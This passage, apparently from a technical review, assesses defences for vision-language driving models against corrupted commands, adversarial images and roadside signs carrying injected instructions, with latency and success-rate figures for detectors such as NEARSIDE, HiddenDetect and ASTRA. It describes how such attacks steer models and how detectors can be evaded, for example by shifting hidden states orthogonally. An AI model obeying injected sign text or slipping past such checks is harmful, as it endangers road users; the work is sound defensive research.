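Eight answers in a row on LLaVA-1.5-13B would take 64 s, which can't account for the 291 s that Qi and colleagues measured. Their time was equivalent to 36 answers on that model and 54 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They allowed answers of up to 512 tokens, against 300 in the tests by Xu and colleagues, but their description of the set-up doesn't give the processor, the number of copies or the batch size. If every copy took as long as a normal answer, the two results would fit about 20 queries plus a fixed 131 s for other work. Two measurements can't confirm that, but they suggest that much of the time went on something other than plain queries.

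The 291 s is therefore the running time of one implementation and doesn't show how long JailGuard must take. Even the lowest estimate, 5.6 s, is 56 times the whole 100 ms budget.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing uses repeated queries to prove something about the result. The system makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, queries the model with every copy and acts on the most common answer. The noise for each pixel value is drawn separately from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The answers have to fall into a few categories, such as "brake" and "continue", so a builder would first have to sort the model's paths into groups. SmoothLLM, which Zhang and colleagues compared with JailGuard, applies the same idea to text. It makes several altered copies of a prompt and combines the answers according to whether they contain a refusal, but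 it can't handle attacks on images.

Let $p$ be the share of all possible noisy copies that would get the answer "brake". An attacker changes the image by $\delta$, whose length $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The share of "brake" answers can't fall below

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The worst case is a flat boundary between the images that get "brake" and those that don't, with the attacker moving straight towards it. "Brake" wins the vote as long as its share stays above one half, which holds for every change shorter than the certified radius

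$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The system has to estimate $p$, the true share of copies that get "brake", from the copies it has tried. The chance that $n$ copies all get "brake" is $p^n$. Setting this to 0.001 gives $p = 0.001^{1/n}$, the lowest share that is still plausible at 99.9 percent confidence when all $n$ copies get "brake".

| Copies, all agreeing | Lower bound on $p$ | Certified radius | Time at 99 ms each |
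|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | none | 0.1 s |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.003σ | 1 s |
| 100 | 0.93 | 1.50σ | 9.9 s |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 2.46σ | 99 s |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 3.20σ | 16.5 min |

One noisy copy can't certify a radius, because the radius exists only if more than half of all noisy copies would get the same answer, and a single answer might be a rare one. Establishing a majority takes at least five copies at 95 percent confidence and at least ten at 99.9 percent, though at that higher level ten copies give a radius too small to be useful in practice. A check that runs once can still catch many attacks, and testers can measure how many, but it can't provide this kind of proof.

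The figures in the table assume the best case, in which every copy gets the same answer. A single different answer reduces the radius from 1.50σ to 1.35σ with 100 copies, and removes the certificate with ten. The confidence level applies to each decision, so at ten decisions a second, a 0.1 percent chance of error could mean one invalid certificate every 100 seconds. Lowering that chance to one in a million reduces the best-case radius for 100 copies from 1.50σ to 1.13σ.

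The radius is also small compared with real attacks. With pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with a $\sigma$ of 0.25 makes an image very grainy. If the model gives a thousand noisy copies the same label, the certified radius is 0.62. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an attacker who spreads the change evenly can alter each value by 0.0016 without leaving that radius, or 0.4 of one step on the usual scale of 255. The attack images that Huang and colleagues used allowed changes of up to 32 steps, 80 times as much. An adversarial patch changes fewer pixels, but by far more. Changing a single colour value from 0 to 1 is a change of length 1, which is outside the certified radius. A larger $\sigma$ would extend the radius, but the model would have to recognize a pedestrian through even heavier noise.

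The certificate guarantees that the vote would stay the same, not that it is right, so a model that fails to detect pedestrians in the dark can get a large certified radius for "continue". The guarantee also covers only the vote, so it doesn't apply to what the car does if the car acts on the driving model's ordinary answer and the noisy copies run as a side check.

### Ways to make repetition cheaper

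Running the copies in parallel saves a lot of time in text generation, because the processor reads the weights once per token and can use them for all the copies. It saves much less in image processing, because the processor has to do the arithmetic for each copy separately. Alpamayo-R1 spends 70 of its 99 ms generating its reasoning. If that time stayed constant for eight copies and the other 29 ms grew eightfold, the batch would need about 300 ms. Two copies would need about 128 ms, which is still over the example car's 100 ms limit.

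Eight separate processors could run eight copies in the time of one. This would fit the time budget if the driving model met its 60 ms allowance and comparing the results took no more than the 15 ms set aside for the check. But eight computers at the 130 W of Nvidia's Thor would draw 1,040 W, and the 100 copies needed for a useful certificate would draw 13 kW. The check also has to wait for the slowest copy. If one query in 100 is late and the delays are independent, at least one of the eight is late in 7.7 percent of decisions, or about once every 1.3 s at ten decisions a second.

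Using fewer copies saves time in proportion. Zhang and colleagues found that JailGuard's accuracy did not drop much with four copies instead of eight. This is plausible for fragile attacks. If each alteration has a 30 percent chance of breaking the attack, at least one of eight copies breaks it 94 percent of the time, and at least one of four does so 76 percent of the time. If each alteration has only a 2 percent chance, those figures fall to 15 percent and 8 percent. Using fewer copies does reduce false alarms, because a harmless scene has fewer chances to produce an odd answer. But four consecutive queries at 60 ms each still take 240 ms, and four copies are too few to produce a certificate even at 95 percent confidence.

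A smaller model makes each copy faster. The small driving networks without a language model take 63 to 85 ms, which is still too slow to run twice in a row within 100 ms. AutoMoT's action part takes 37 ms when it reuses stored reasoning, so two copies would take 74 ms, but a mistake in that reasoning would affect both equally. A specialized network that only decides whether an obstacle is in the car's path might take 5 ms, so ten copies would fit into 50 ms on its own processor. Their vote would measure only how stable that network's answer is, and the driving model may react quite differently to the same image.

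The car also receives a new image every 100 ms, so it could compare its answers for the last five frames without extra queries and stay within the budget. But a patch on a van appears in all five frames, so it could cause the same wrong answer in each. When a pedestrian steps out, the answer for the newest frame correctly differs from the other four, and a majority vote would delay braking by two more frames, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 m.

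Finally, a builder can run the vote in advance and train one model to imitate it. For a million training images with 100 noisy copies each, at 99 ms per query, the voting takes about 115 days on one processor, which is practical for a company with hundreds of them. In the car, the trained model needs one query per decision, or one forward pass if it predicts only how strongly the copies would have disagreed. A small network that predicts only this disagreement could run within the 15 ms.

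Either version adds little computing time on the road, but both lose the certificate because the proof applies only to the vote over noisy copies. The imitator is a different function that gives similar answers on images like its training images, and an attacker can look for images on which the two differ. To certify the imitator's answers, the builder would have to run it on noisy copies and take a vote again.

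## Whether the input can be restricted instead

An input restriction limits, rewrites or rejects what the driving model receives. It doesn't require another run of the model, so a simple one takes almost no time. A car receives commands from passengers, text from its navigation software and images from its cameras, which often include text on signs. The car can drive for a while without a passenger's command but not without camera images, so a restriction that is harmless for commands can be dangerous for images.

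### Passenger commands

A car that accepts spoken commands first turns them into text, and speech recognition makes mistakes. Small errors in the text can change how the car drives, as Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues found in *ReasonBreak* (2026). They corrupted the text input of two Nvidia models, Alpamayo 1 (described in the *Alpamayo-R1* paper) and its successor Alpamayo 1.5, and left the camera images unchanged. The corruptions altered capital letters, scrambled words and introduced wrong characters, but kept the meaning. The attacker could see only the models' outputs.

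In the open-loop test, the models planned from 195 recorded scenes, and their plans had no effect on what they saw next. An attack succeeded if any of up to 100 corrupted versions of the text worked. In the closed-loop test, the models drove through 50 simulated clips and received one randomly corrupted text at each step. Teymoorianfard and colleagues measured the car's distance from its recorded position at each step $t$, with corrupted text ($d'_t$) and with clean text ($d^0_t$). The attack succeeded if $d'_t$ exceeded $d^0_t$ by more than 0.5 m for at least four steps in a row.

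| Successful attacks | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open loop: overall reasoning changed | 83.6% | 42.2% |
| Open loop: reasoning at least twice as long | 24.8% | 10.2% |
| Open loop: average path error up by more than 1 m | 33.6% | 11.5% |
| Closed loop: excess deviation above 0.5 m | 72% | 48% |
| Closed loop: excess deviation above 3 m | 32% | 20% |

The path figures are higher in the closed-loop test partly because the threshold is lower and partly because small errors add up as the car drives. A deviation of 0.5 m isn't necessarily dangerous. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m of room on each side, and the measure also counts a car that is only ahead of or behind its recorded position. Two clean runs can also differ by chance, so some of the 72 percent may be random variation. But a sideways deviation of 3 m would put the car in the next lane, and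 successful attacks on Alpamayo 1 caused about three or four extra collisions in the 50 clips.

Longer reasoning also delays the car's response, and the delay rises linearly with the number of reasoning tokens. Li, Liang and colleagues measured 18 ms per token for the published Alpamayo-R1. At that rate, going from 40 tokens to 80 adds 0.72 s, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 10 m.

As with ADvLM, a filter for harmful requests would not have flagged these commands. Teymoorianfard and colleagues also tried clean text with malicious instructions, and both models largely ignored it.

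Their own defence rewrites the text with fixed rules:

1. It converts all letters to lower case.
2. It deletes every character that is not a letter or a digit.
3. It tidies the spaces.
4. It replaces misspelt words with the closest match in a small fixed vocabulary.
5. It restores minimal formatting.

For example, "tUrn  rihgt!! at teh ligths" becomes "turn right at the lights". This normaliser adds almost no delay. It cut the success rate of attacks on overall reasoning from 0.836 to 0.428. These figures are apparently for Alpamayo 1 in the open-loop test, because the starting value there is also 0.836. If the rules had restored the original text every time, attacks could have succeeded only through random variation in the model's output. So either the rules missed many corruptions or the model's reasoning varies a lot even when the input is the same.

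The normaliser also reduced successful attacks on the path. However, the drop in successful reasoning attacks is a poor measure of road safety, because changes in reasoning were only weakly correlated with changes in path. On Alpamayo 1, successful path attacks raised the open-loop collision rate by 5.8 percentage points, while successful attacks on overall reasoning slightly lowered it.

Teymoorianfard and colleagues say that the normaliser doesn't address adaptive attacks, changes of meaning or attacks through the camera. An adaptive attacker could look for errors that the vocabulary turns into the wrong word. "Right" and "eight" differ only in their first letter, so "ight" could become either.

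A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds too surprising. If the model gives the $n$ tokens of a command the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i\right)$$

Eight tokens with a probability of 0.1 each have a perplexity of 10. If spelling errors add six fragments with a probability of 0.001 each, the perplexity of the whole text rises to 72. The text already exists, so scoring it takes one forward pass. Teymoorianfard and colleagues decided against filtering by perplexity because someone has to choose a threshold and because the filter discards commands instead of correcting them. An unusual place name can also raise perplexity as much as a spelling error, and a false but fluent command passes.

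They also ruled out having a language model correct the text, because it would be too slow in real time. That is true if the text changes at every step, as in their closed-loop test. But a passenger usually gives a command once, so the car could take a second to correct it and reuse the result for every later frame. Only urgent commands such as "stop" can't wait, and a button or a few fixed words can handle those.

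A builder can go further and match each request to a fixed list of commands, such as "change lane left" or "pull over at the next safe place", and give the driving model only the standard wording. Passengers can then no longer make unusual requests, and handling those is one reason to use a language model, but the car can still drive. If nothing matches, it can keep to its route and ask the passenger to repeat the request. Someone who controls the microphone could still pick a command that is dangerous at that moment, so the car must also check that each command is safe to carry out.

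### Navigation text

Alpamayo 1.5 also accepts navigation commands as text. Corrupting them changed the path in 12.4 percent of open-loop scenes, about as often as corrupting the main text.

This channel is easier to restrict because software writes the text. The navigation system can send the type of turn and the distance as data, and a template in the car can put them into a sentence that is always spelt the same way. A general normaliser is riskier here. A rule that deletes all punctuation would change "exit in 1.5 km" to "exit in 15 km" unless it makes an exception for decimal points.

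The template should also be short. On Alpamayo 1, path attacks succeeded in 15.4 percent of scenes when the text had 12 tokens, 33.6 percent with 29 tokens and 53.0 percent with 51. The driving model usually doesn't need street names or other details meant for the passenger.

A correctly spelt instruction can still be wrong, for instance because someone has tampered with the route. The car can compare each turn with its stored map and reject one that leads the wrong way down a one-way street. If it rejects a valid instruction by mistake, it misses a turn and needs a new route.

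### Text on signs

Restrictions on text inputs don't apply to words that the model reads through its cameras, such as those on an attacker's roadside sign. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this gap.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) automated the design of such signs. Their program searches for the wording and colours that most often make the model output the attacker's chosen command across a set of images. They tested the signs on DriveLM, which asks a VLM a series of questions about the scene before choosing an action. With OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o as the VLM, the attack succeeded 81.8 percent of the time. In simulated drone landings, the attack succeeded if a sign on a crowded roof made the model choose to land there. The paper reports a success rate of 68.1 percent in its introduction and 72.8 percent in its results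 table.

The signs also worked on images that the program had not used in its search. On these DriveLM images, GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen command in 81.9 percent of cases with a sign, compared with 2.1 percent without one. The signs had a much smaller effect on InternVL2.5, an open model, which gave the attacker's command in 51.3 percent of cases with a sign and 33.1 percent without one.

The DriveLM tests used still images, and neither VLM was trained specifically for driving. Burbano and colleagues also photographed printed signs with the camera of a small robot car facing an obstacle. GPT-4o's answer was to proceed in 88 percent of cases with the sign on the obstacle, 92.5 percent with the sign beside it, and 4 percent with no sign. One answer included a warning that the car could hit something if it moved forward, but still followed the sign.

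The simplest restriction is to detect text in each image and paint over it. That would block these signs, but also "road closed", "no entry" and the words on a roadworker's stop sign. Painting over a sign that someone is holding may also hide part of the person. A filter that blocks only certain words is easy to avoid. For example, "Turn izquierda", which mixes English and Spanish, also made GPT-4o turn left.

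The same words on a sign can be necessary to follow in one place and dangerous to follow in another. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue et al., 2026) illustrates this with three driving scenes, each containing a sign that reads "TURN RIGHT". In the first, the sign directs the car around a roadblock. In the second, it belongs to a car park and is irrelevant to the car's route. In the third, an attacker has put it up to send the car off a cliff. The model has to distinguish between these signs, because it would hit the roadblock if it ignored them all and drive off the cliff if it obeyed them all.

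A builder could let the car obey only signs from trusted sources. Burbano and colleagues argue that this works in closed settings, such as a smart speaker that accepts commands only from members of a household. On a public street, the car can't know in advance who may need to direct it, and their example is roadworkers with handheld signs. Keeping only text on official-looking signs wouldn't solve the problem either, because an attacker can print one.

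Mobileye, a supplier of self-driving systems, told Ismail (2026) for *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* that its system gives less weight to a new sign if other cars haven't followed it. This could help against a fake sign on a busy road, but the first car to reach a real road closure has no evidence from other cars. Mobileye also said that the attack would matter only if a car relied solely on a vision-language-action model, and an unnamed source at a self-driving company told Ismail that no production car does so yet.

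Chang and colleagues instead have models judge each instruction in context. One extra model call lists the instructions visible in the image, and another decides whether they should override the user's request. With GPT-4o, this reduced the share of misleading instructions followed from 8.0 to 0.7 percent and raised the share of useful ones followed from 65 to 99 percent. With DeepSeek-VL, a smaller model, the system still followed only 38 percent of useful instructions. The main test sets covered image editing and household tasks, so the figures may not apply to driving.

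Two extra model calls won't fit into 100 ms, but a car at 50 km/h takes 3.6 s to reach a sign 50 m ahead, so there may be time for a slower check. A builder could let words such as "stop" take effect immediately and hold back words such as "proceed" until that check has finished. Anyone with a printed stop sign could then halt the car. "Turn right" fits neither group, because going straight on may be just as dangerous as turning.

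### Cleaning the camera image

Image cleaning is meant to remove an attacker's noise and keep the scene. JPEG compression discards fine detail, a median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and bit-depth reduction leaves fewer shades of each colour. Total variation minimisation smooths small differences between neighbouring pixels. A learned purifier is a network trained to redraw the image without the noise.

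*NutVLM* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with its own defence on Dolphins, a driving VLM. The scores combine several measures of how well the model answers questions about a scene, and higher is better.

| Cleaning method | Clean images | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.03 | 40.86 |
| JPEG compression | 43.20 | 39.25 |
| Total variation minimisation | 38.15 | 34.20 |
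| Median filter | 45.25 | 40.05 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 45.10 | 40.60 |
| Learned purifier (NRP) | 45.55 | 40.75 |
| NutVLM | 46.83 | 41.74 |

Under the strongest attack, the model scored lower with each of the five standard cleaning methods than with no cleaning. JPEG compression also lowered the score on clean images by 1.8 points, nearly half of the 4.2 points lost to the attack. Some of the other differences are small enough to be chance, and answers to questions don't show whether the car would have braked in time.

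Lost detail matters most for distant objects. In an image 1,920 pixels wide from a camera with a 120-degree view, a person half a metre wide at 100 m is about three pixels wide. A median filter with a 7-by-7 neighbourhood would erase the person, because most pixels in every neighbourhood are background.

Diffusion purification is more thorough. It adds noise to the image and then removes the noise step by step, using a model that has learned what natural images look like. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) describes the slowdown this causes as an obstacle to real-time use with large VLMs. *DBLP* (2025) presents a faster version that takes 0.2 s per image, twice the example car's whole time budget. Cleaning the images from six cameras in turn would take 1.2 s, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 17 m.

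All these methods assume that the attack looks different from an ordinary scene. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) presents MIRAGE, an attack designed to break this assumption. It targets models that map lanes and road edges from camera images. MIRAGE generates altered scenes with a diffusion model trained on real driving images, so there is no unusual noise to remove. A printed sign also gets through if the cleaning leaves real signs legible, because the attacker's sign then stays legible too.

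Adversarial patches are too large and too strong for light smoothing to remove. NutVLM covers in grey any areas that a reconstruction network reproduces poorly. On a test with traffic signs, this raised the score by 6.4 points under the weakest attack but by only 2.8 under the strongest. Peng and colleagues note that the benefit shrinks as patches grow, because the patch has already hidden information the model needs, and covering the patch doesn't restore it.

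When noise is spread over the whole image, NutVLM leaves the image unchanged and adds a computed string to the text instruction. The published example is a string of meaningless words and exclamation marks. The *ReasonBreak* normaliser would delete or "correct" most of it, so a builder using both defences has to run the normaliser before adding the string.

### Rejecting a frame while the car is moving

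When a chatbot refuses a request, usually the only consequence is that the user gets no answer, but a car keeps moving when a filter rejects a camera frame. It travels 1.4 m per frame in the example of 50 km/h and ten frames a second. Peng and colleagues criticise detectors that can only accept or reject an input, because rejections interrupt the service.

In the earlier example, a pedestrian steps out 22 m ahead and the car just manages to stop. If the filter rejects the first frame that shows the pedestrian, the car loses 0.1 s and hits them at about 13 km/h. If it rejects five frames in a row, the car hits them at about 32 km/h.

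Short gaps in the input are often harmless, as in the frozen-image test by Huang, Wan and colleagues. But unlike the gaps in that test, a filter's gaps depend on what is in the image. Successive frames are nearly identical, so a low sun or an odd billboard that triggers the filter once will probably trigger it again. This makes long gaps more likely than they would be if rejections were independent, in which case a filter that wrongly rejected 2 percent of frames would reject all five frames in only about one of every 300 million five-frame sequences.

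If a filter rejects frames, an attacker can disrupt the driving model without making it misread the scene. A poster that triggers the filter in every frame leaves the model without images for as long as the poster is in view.

The builder can reduce the effect of a rejection by rejecting only the affected camera's image or reusing that camera's last accepted one. The model may drive badly with a blank image if its training never included one, and an old image doesn't show a pedestrian who has appeared since. Radar and laser scanners can still detect obstacles, but they can't detect the colour of a traffic light. If the rejections continue, the car needs a fallback manoeuvre that suits its surroundings, because stopping at once on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway can be more dangerous than driving on.

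## Reading the verdict from the model's own internal signals

As the driving model processes camera images, it computes intermediate values that a check inside the model can read. Such a check needs no extra query and removes nothing from the input.

### What the first pass makes available

A language model is a stack of layers, usually several dozen. Each layer gives every token a new vector, its hidden state. A token's hidden state can draw on all the tokens before it, so the hidden state of the last input token reflects the whole input, both images and text. The model converts that token's hidden state at the top layer into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits determine the first token of the answer.

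Comparing a hidden state of 4,096 numbers with a stored vector takes about 8,000 arithmetic operations. A model with seven billion parameters needs about 14 billion operations for each token it processes, so the comparison adds less than a millionth of the computation needed for one token.

The verdict can also be ready before the model finishes planning. Alpamayo-R1 takes 20 ms to encode the images and run the first pass through its language model, but its path is ready only after 99 ms because it writes its reasoning first. A check on the first pass would have almost 80 ms to finish without delaying the car. A VLA that computes its action in a single pass leaves much less time, unless the check reads a middle layer.

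The builder needs access to these values. Vendors of closed models sometimes provide a few of the logits, but hidden states are usually available only to someone who has the model's weights and controls the software that runs it. A carmaker that distils its own model from Alpamayo would meet both conditions. It would have to refit the check after every change to the model, because retraining the model or storing its weights in fewer bits shifts the hidden states.

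Researchers have developed several checks of this kind for chatbots and tested them on jailbreaks, so the results don't show whether the checks would detect a perception attack.

### The direction from clean to attacked images

NEARSIDE, which Huang and colleagues published in 2024, is an early detector of this kind for adversarial images. It starts with $n$ pairs of inputs, each with a clean image and an attacked one. For every input, it takes the hidden state $E$ of the last input token in the top layer. The average difference within the pairs gives the "attacking direction":

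$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(E_i^{\text{attacked}} - E_i^{\text{clean}}\right)$$

The score of an input $x$ is its projection on that direction, which measures how far its hidden state lies along $D$:

$$s(x) = \frac{E(x)\cdot D}{\lVert D\rVert}$$

The threshold $t$ is the average score of all the training inputs, and NEARSIDE flags any input with $s(x) > t$.

Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, but an invented example with three shows the calculation. Suppose there are two training pairs:

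| Training input | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image 1 | (1, 0, 2) | 2 |
| Attacked image 1 | (3, 2, 2) | 4 |
| Clean image 2 | (0, 1, 1) | 1 |
| Attacked image 2 | (2, 1, 5) | 5 |

The differences are (2, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 4), so $D$ = (2, 1, 2), which has length 3. The first clean image scores (1·2 + 0·1 + 2·2)/3 = 2, and the other scores are calculated the same way. The threshold is the average score, 3. A new input with the hidden state (2, 2, 3) scores 4, so NEARSIDE flags it. An input with the hidden state (1, 2, 1) scores 2 and passes.

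In the same example, an attack can get through by moving the hidden state from (1, 2, 1) to (4, −4, 1). This shift is more than twice as long as $D$ but at right angles to it, so the score stays at 2 and the input passes.

To fit and test NEARSIDE, Huang and colleagues built RADAR, a dataset of 4,000 samples. Each sample contains a clean photograph, an attacked copy, a question, and the model's answer to the question for each image. The attacks target LLaVA in half the samples and MiniGPT-4 in the other half, and each half is split into 500 training samples and three test sets of 500. Huang and colleagues kept a sample only if two other models both judged the answer to the clean image harmless and the answer to the attacked image harmful.

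NEARSIDE's average accuracy was 83.1 percent on LLaVA and 93.5 percent on MiniGPT-4, while JailGuard, the baseline, did little better than chance. NEARSIDE's accuracy varied widely between test sets. On MiniGPT-4, it classified every input in one set correctly but caught only 63 percent of the attacks in another. On LLaVA's hardest set, it caught 43 percent of the attacks.

The threshold caused much of the trouble there. With a lower one, NEARSIDE would have caught 88 percent of the attacks in that set, but judging from the published precision and recall, the false alarm rate would have risen from about 1 percent to about 7 percent. Huang and colleagues also found that threshold by looking at the test results, which a builder can't do for attacks that haven't happened yet.

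A check on LLaVA takes 0.14 s on average over 20 inputs, including the whole pass through the model. In a car, the driving model makes this pass anyway, so the check adds only the projection.

Huang and colleagues also tried to reuse a direction on a different model. They fitted a linear map between the two models' hidden states, using 5,000 clean inputs and no attacks on the second model. Accuracy averaged 85 percent when they moved the direction from LLaVA to MiniGPT-4, and 69 percent the other way. On LLaVA, the direction from MiniGPT-4 raised false alarms on between 22 and 58 percent of clean inputs, depending on the test set. A carmaker therefore can't count on a direction from a published model working on its own distilled version.

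### Signals in the model's vocabulary

Some checks use the model's logits, which are its scores for each possible next token. In *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) use the logits at the start of the answer. They observed that a model usually has one or two strong candidates for its first token when a request is harmless, and more when it is a jailbreak.

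Single-Pass Detection takes the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five positions of the answer and records the negative logarithm of each probability. If the three most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.02, the values are 0.11, 3.00 and 3.91, while probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20 give 0.92, 1.20 and 1.61. A support vector machine, a standard classifier that learns a boundary between two groups, turns the 250 values into a verdict.

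On Llama 2, a text-only chatbot, Single-Pass Detection caught 99.8 percent of jailbreaks and flagged at most 0.25 percent of harmless requests in each of two test sets. On Vicuna, another chatbot, it caught 93.7 percent of jailbreaks and flagged about 12 percent of harmless requests. The detector was trained on the same types of attack it was tested on. The check took 0.23 s on Llama 2 and 0.36 s on Vicuna, while SmoothLLM with ten copies took 19 to 25 s.

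Despite its name, the method needs more than one forward pass in the sense used here. Each set of logits after the first depends on the tokens already generated, so the model has to generate four tokens before it can compute the fifth set. This adds no computation if the driving model writes text anyway. At Alpamayo-R1's published speed, the four tokens take 7 ms, so the verdict would still arrive long before the path. A VLA that outputs only numbers doesn't produce these logits.

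Single-Pass Detection can also work with a closed model. OpenAI made the top five logits available for its models, and Candogan and colleagues tested a version that uses only those logits at 25 positions. It caught 85 percent of attacks on GPT-4 and flagged 9.5 percent of harmless requests, though the test included only 40 attacks.

A driving model may also give several first words similar probabilities because the junction is confusing, and the signal would then look much like the one an attack produces. A builder would have to include many difficult but harmless scenes in the training data.

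HiddenDetect looks for signs that the model is close to refusing. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, collected about 20 tokens that are common in refusals, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "dangerous". They built a refusal vector $r$ with one entry per vocabulary token, set to 1 for these tokens and 0 for all others. The check converts the last token's hidden state at each layer $l$ into vocabulary scores $h_l$ and computes the cosine similarity

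$$F_l = \frac{h_l\cdot r}{\lVert h_l\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}$$

It then computes the area under these values across the layers that react most to unsafe requests, and flags the input if the area exceeds a threshold. Suppose an unsafe request has similarities of 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.014 in four neighbouring layers. The area is 0.0125 + 0.0175 + 0.0170 = 0.047. For a harmless request with similarities of 0.005, 0.006, 0.007 and 0.006, the area is 0.0185, so a threshold of 0.03 would flag only the unsafe request.

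HiddenDetect needs no training, only a few safe and unsafe prompts for choosing which layers to use. In LLaVA, these are layers 16 to 29. In one test with harmful text in images, the detection score (where 0.5 is chance) was 0.83 with the chosen layers, 0.64 with all layers, and 0.50 with the chosen layers left out. Jiang and colleagues found that the refusal signal peaks in later layers when part of the request is in an image, and that attacks succeed more often when the peak comes late.

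The average detection score over four test sets was 0.92 on LLaVA, 0.90 on CogVLM and 0.83 on Qwen-VL, compared with 0.68 to 0.76 for JailGuard. Jiang and colleagues give no running time. Most of the extra work is multiplying the hidden states by the model's output matrix, which takes up about 260 MB in a model of LLaVA's size. Nvidia's Thor computer could read the matrix from memory in about 1 ms, so the check should be fast enough for a car. But a driving model may never have learned to refuse anything, so there may be no refusal signal to read.

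### Telling an attack from an unfamiliar scene

A detector can learn what normal inputs look like and flag everything else. It needs no examples of attacks, but it also flags harmless inputs that are new to it. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with one such detector, JailDAM. In JailDAM's original test, 95 percent of the inputs it flagged were attacks. That share fell to 57 percent when Hua and colleagues added harmless inputs from new fields, such as medical images. A car with such a detector might raise an alarm at a carnival parade or an overturned lorry.

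Representational Contrastive Scoring measures the distance to known attacks as well as to known harmless inputs. It first finds the layer that best separates harmful prompts from nearly identical harmless ones, which is layer 16 in LLaVA. A small network then compresses the last token's hidden state from 4,096 numbers to 256, and its training moves harmless and malicious inputs apart. One version of the score treats each training dataset as a cluster and computes

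$$s(x) = \min_{\text{harmless}} d(x) - \min_{\text{malicious}} d(x)$$

where $d(x)$ is the distance to a cluster, adjusted for how widely the cluster spreads in each direction. The other version uses the distances to the 50th-nearest harmless and malicious examples.

Suppose an unusual street scene is at a distance of 9 from the nearest harmless cluster and 12 from the nearest malicious one. Its score is −3, so it passes with a threshold of 0. A detector that used only the harmless clusters, with a distance limit of 5, would flag the scene. An attacked input at a distance of 8 from the nearest harmless cluster and 4 from the nearest malicious one scores +4, so the check flags it.

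Hua and colleagues trained the system on 1,000 harmless and 1,000 malicious inputs and tested it on datasets with different content. They kept FigStep, an attack that puts the harmful request into a picture as text, out of the training data and included it in the tests. They also ran HiddenDetect and JailGuard on the same tests.

| | LLaVA: attacks caught | LLaVA: false alarms | Qwen2.5-VL: attacks caught | Qwen2.5-VL: false alarms |
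|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, clusters | 97% | 15% | 98% | 24% |
| Contrastive, neighbours | 94% | 10% | 96% | 18% |
| HiddenDetect | 80% | 17% | 85% | 37% |
| JailGuard | 86% | 35% | 64% | 52% |

The contrastive figures are averages over 20 training runs. They come from the layer with the best detection score for the cluster version, and the layer with the fewest false alarms for the neighbour version. Results varied a lot between runs. The neighbour version's false-alarm rate on LLaVA had a standard deviation of six percentage points, which Hua and colleagues attribute to training a network of over a million parameters on only 2,000 inputs.

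Even the lowest average false-alarm rate, 10 percent, is far too high for driving. Hua and colleagues suggest raising the threshold until the rate falls below 1 percent. They expect detection to remain high but don't report how many attacks the system would catch at that threshold.

Good results on FigStep didn't carry over to every new attack. Hua and colleagues also tested the system on conversations in which each message looks harmless and the malicious aim emerges gradually. The system failed to detect this attack when the training data contained no examples of it, but detected it almost perfectly when given five to ten. A builder can therefore respond quickly to a new attack once someone has recorded a few cases, but the first cars to encounter it would have little protection.

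The neighbour version added 26 ms to a pass of 638 ms, and the cluster version added 36 ms. Hua and colleagues call this overhead of 4 to 6 percent negligible, which is fair for a chatbot. But the example car has only 15 ms for a check that starts after the driving model has finished. If the check starts after the first pass instead, it can run while the model writes its reasoning. The check could probably also be made faster, because the arithmetic in such a small network takes far less than a millisecond on a modern graphics card, and most of the 26 ms is likely software overhead.

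### Correcting the hidden state instead of raising an alarm

ASTRA changes the model's hidden states so that an attack has less effect. *Steering Away from Harm* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2024) made 16 attacked images and hid random parts of each one 96 times to find which parts did most to make the model begin its answer with "Sure". It then compared the hidden states with and without those parts and averaged the differences to get a steering vector $v$. This vector is similar to NEARSIDE's $D$ but is based only on the parts of the image that matter most to the attack.

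As the model generates its answer, ASTRA replaces the hidden state $h$ of each new token, at one layer, with

$$h - \alpha\,\max\!\left(\frac{(h-h_0)\cdot v}{\lVert h-h_0\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}\,\lVert h\rVert,\ 0\right)\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $h_0$ is the average hidden state over many inputs, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between $h - h_0$ and the steering vector $v$. If the cosine isn't positive, the maximum is 0 and the hidden state doesn't change. Otherwise, ASTRA subtracts more as the angle gets smaller.

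The correction adds almost no time. The time per token rose from 173.19 to 173.77 ms on MiniGPT-4 and from 40.68 to 40.69 ms on LLaVA-1.5. The success rate of jailbreaks with image noise fell from 45–54 percent to 9–15 percent on MiniGPT-4, and from 67–76 percent to 5–18 percent on Qwen2-VL. Scores on ordinary tasks changed by about two points at most.

ASTRA's protection was uneven against attacks that differed from the 16 images. It cut the success rate of text-only jailbreaks on LLaVA-1.5 from 93 to 15 percent, but on Qwen2-VL it cut the success rate of pictures that combined a generated image with harmful text only from 61 to 40 percent.

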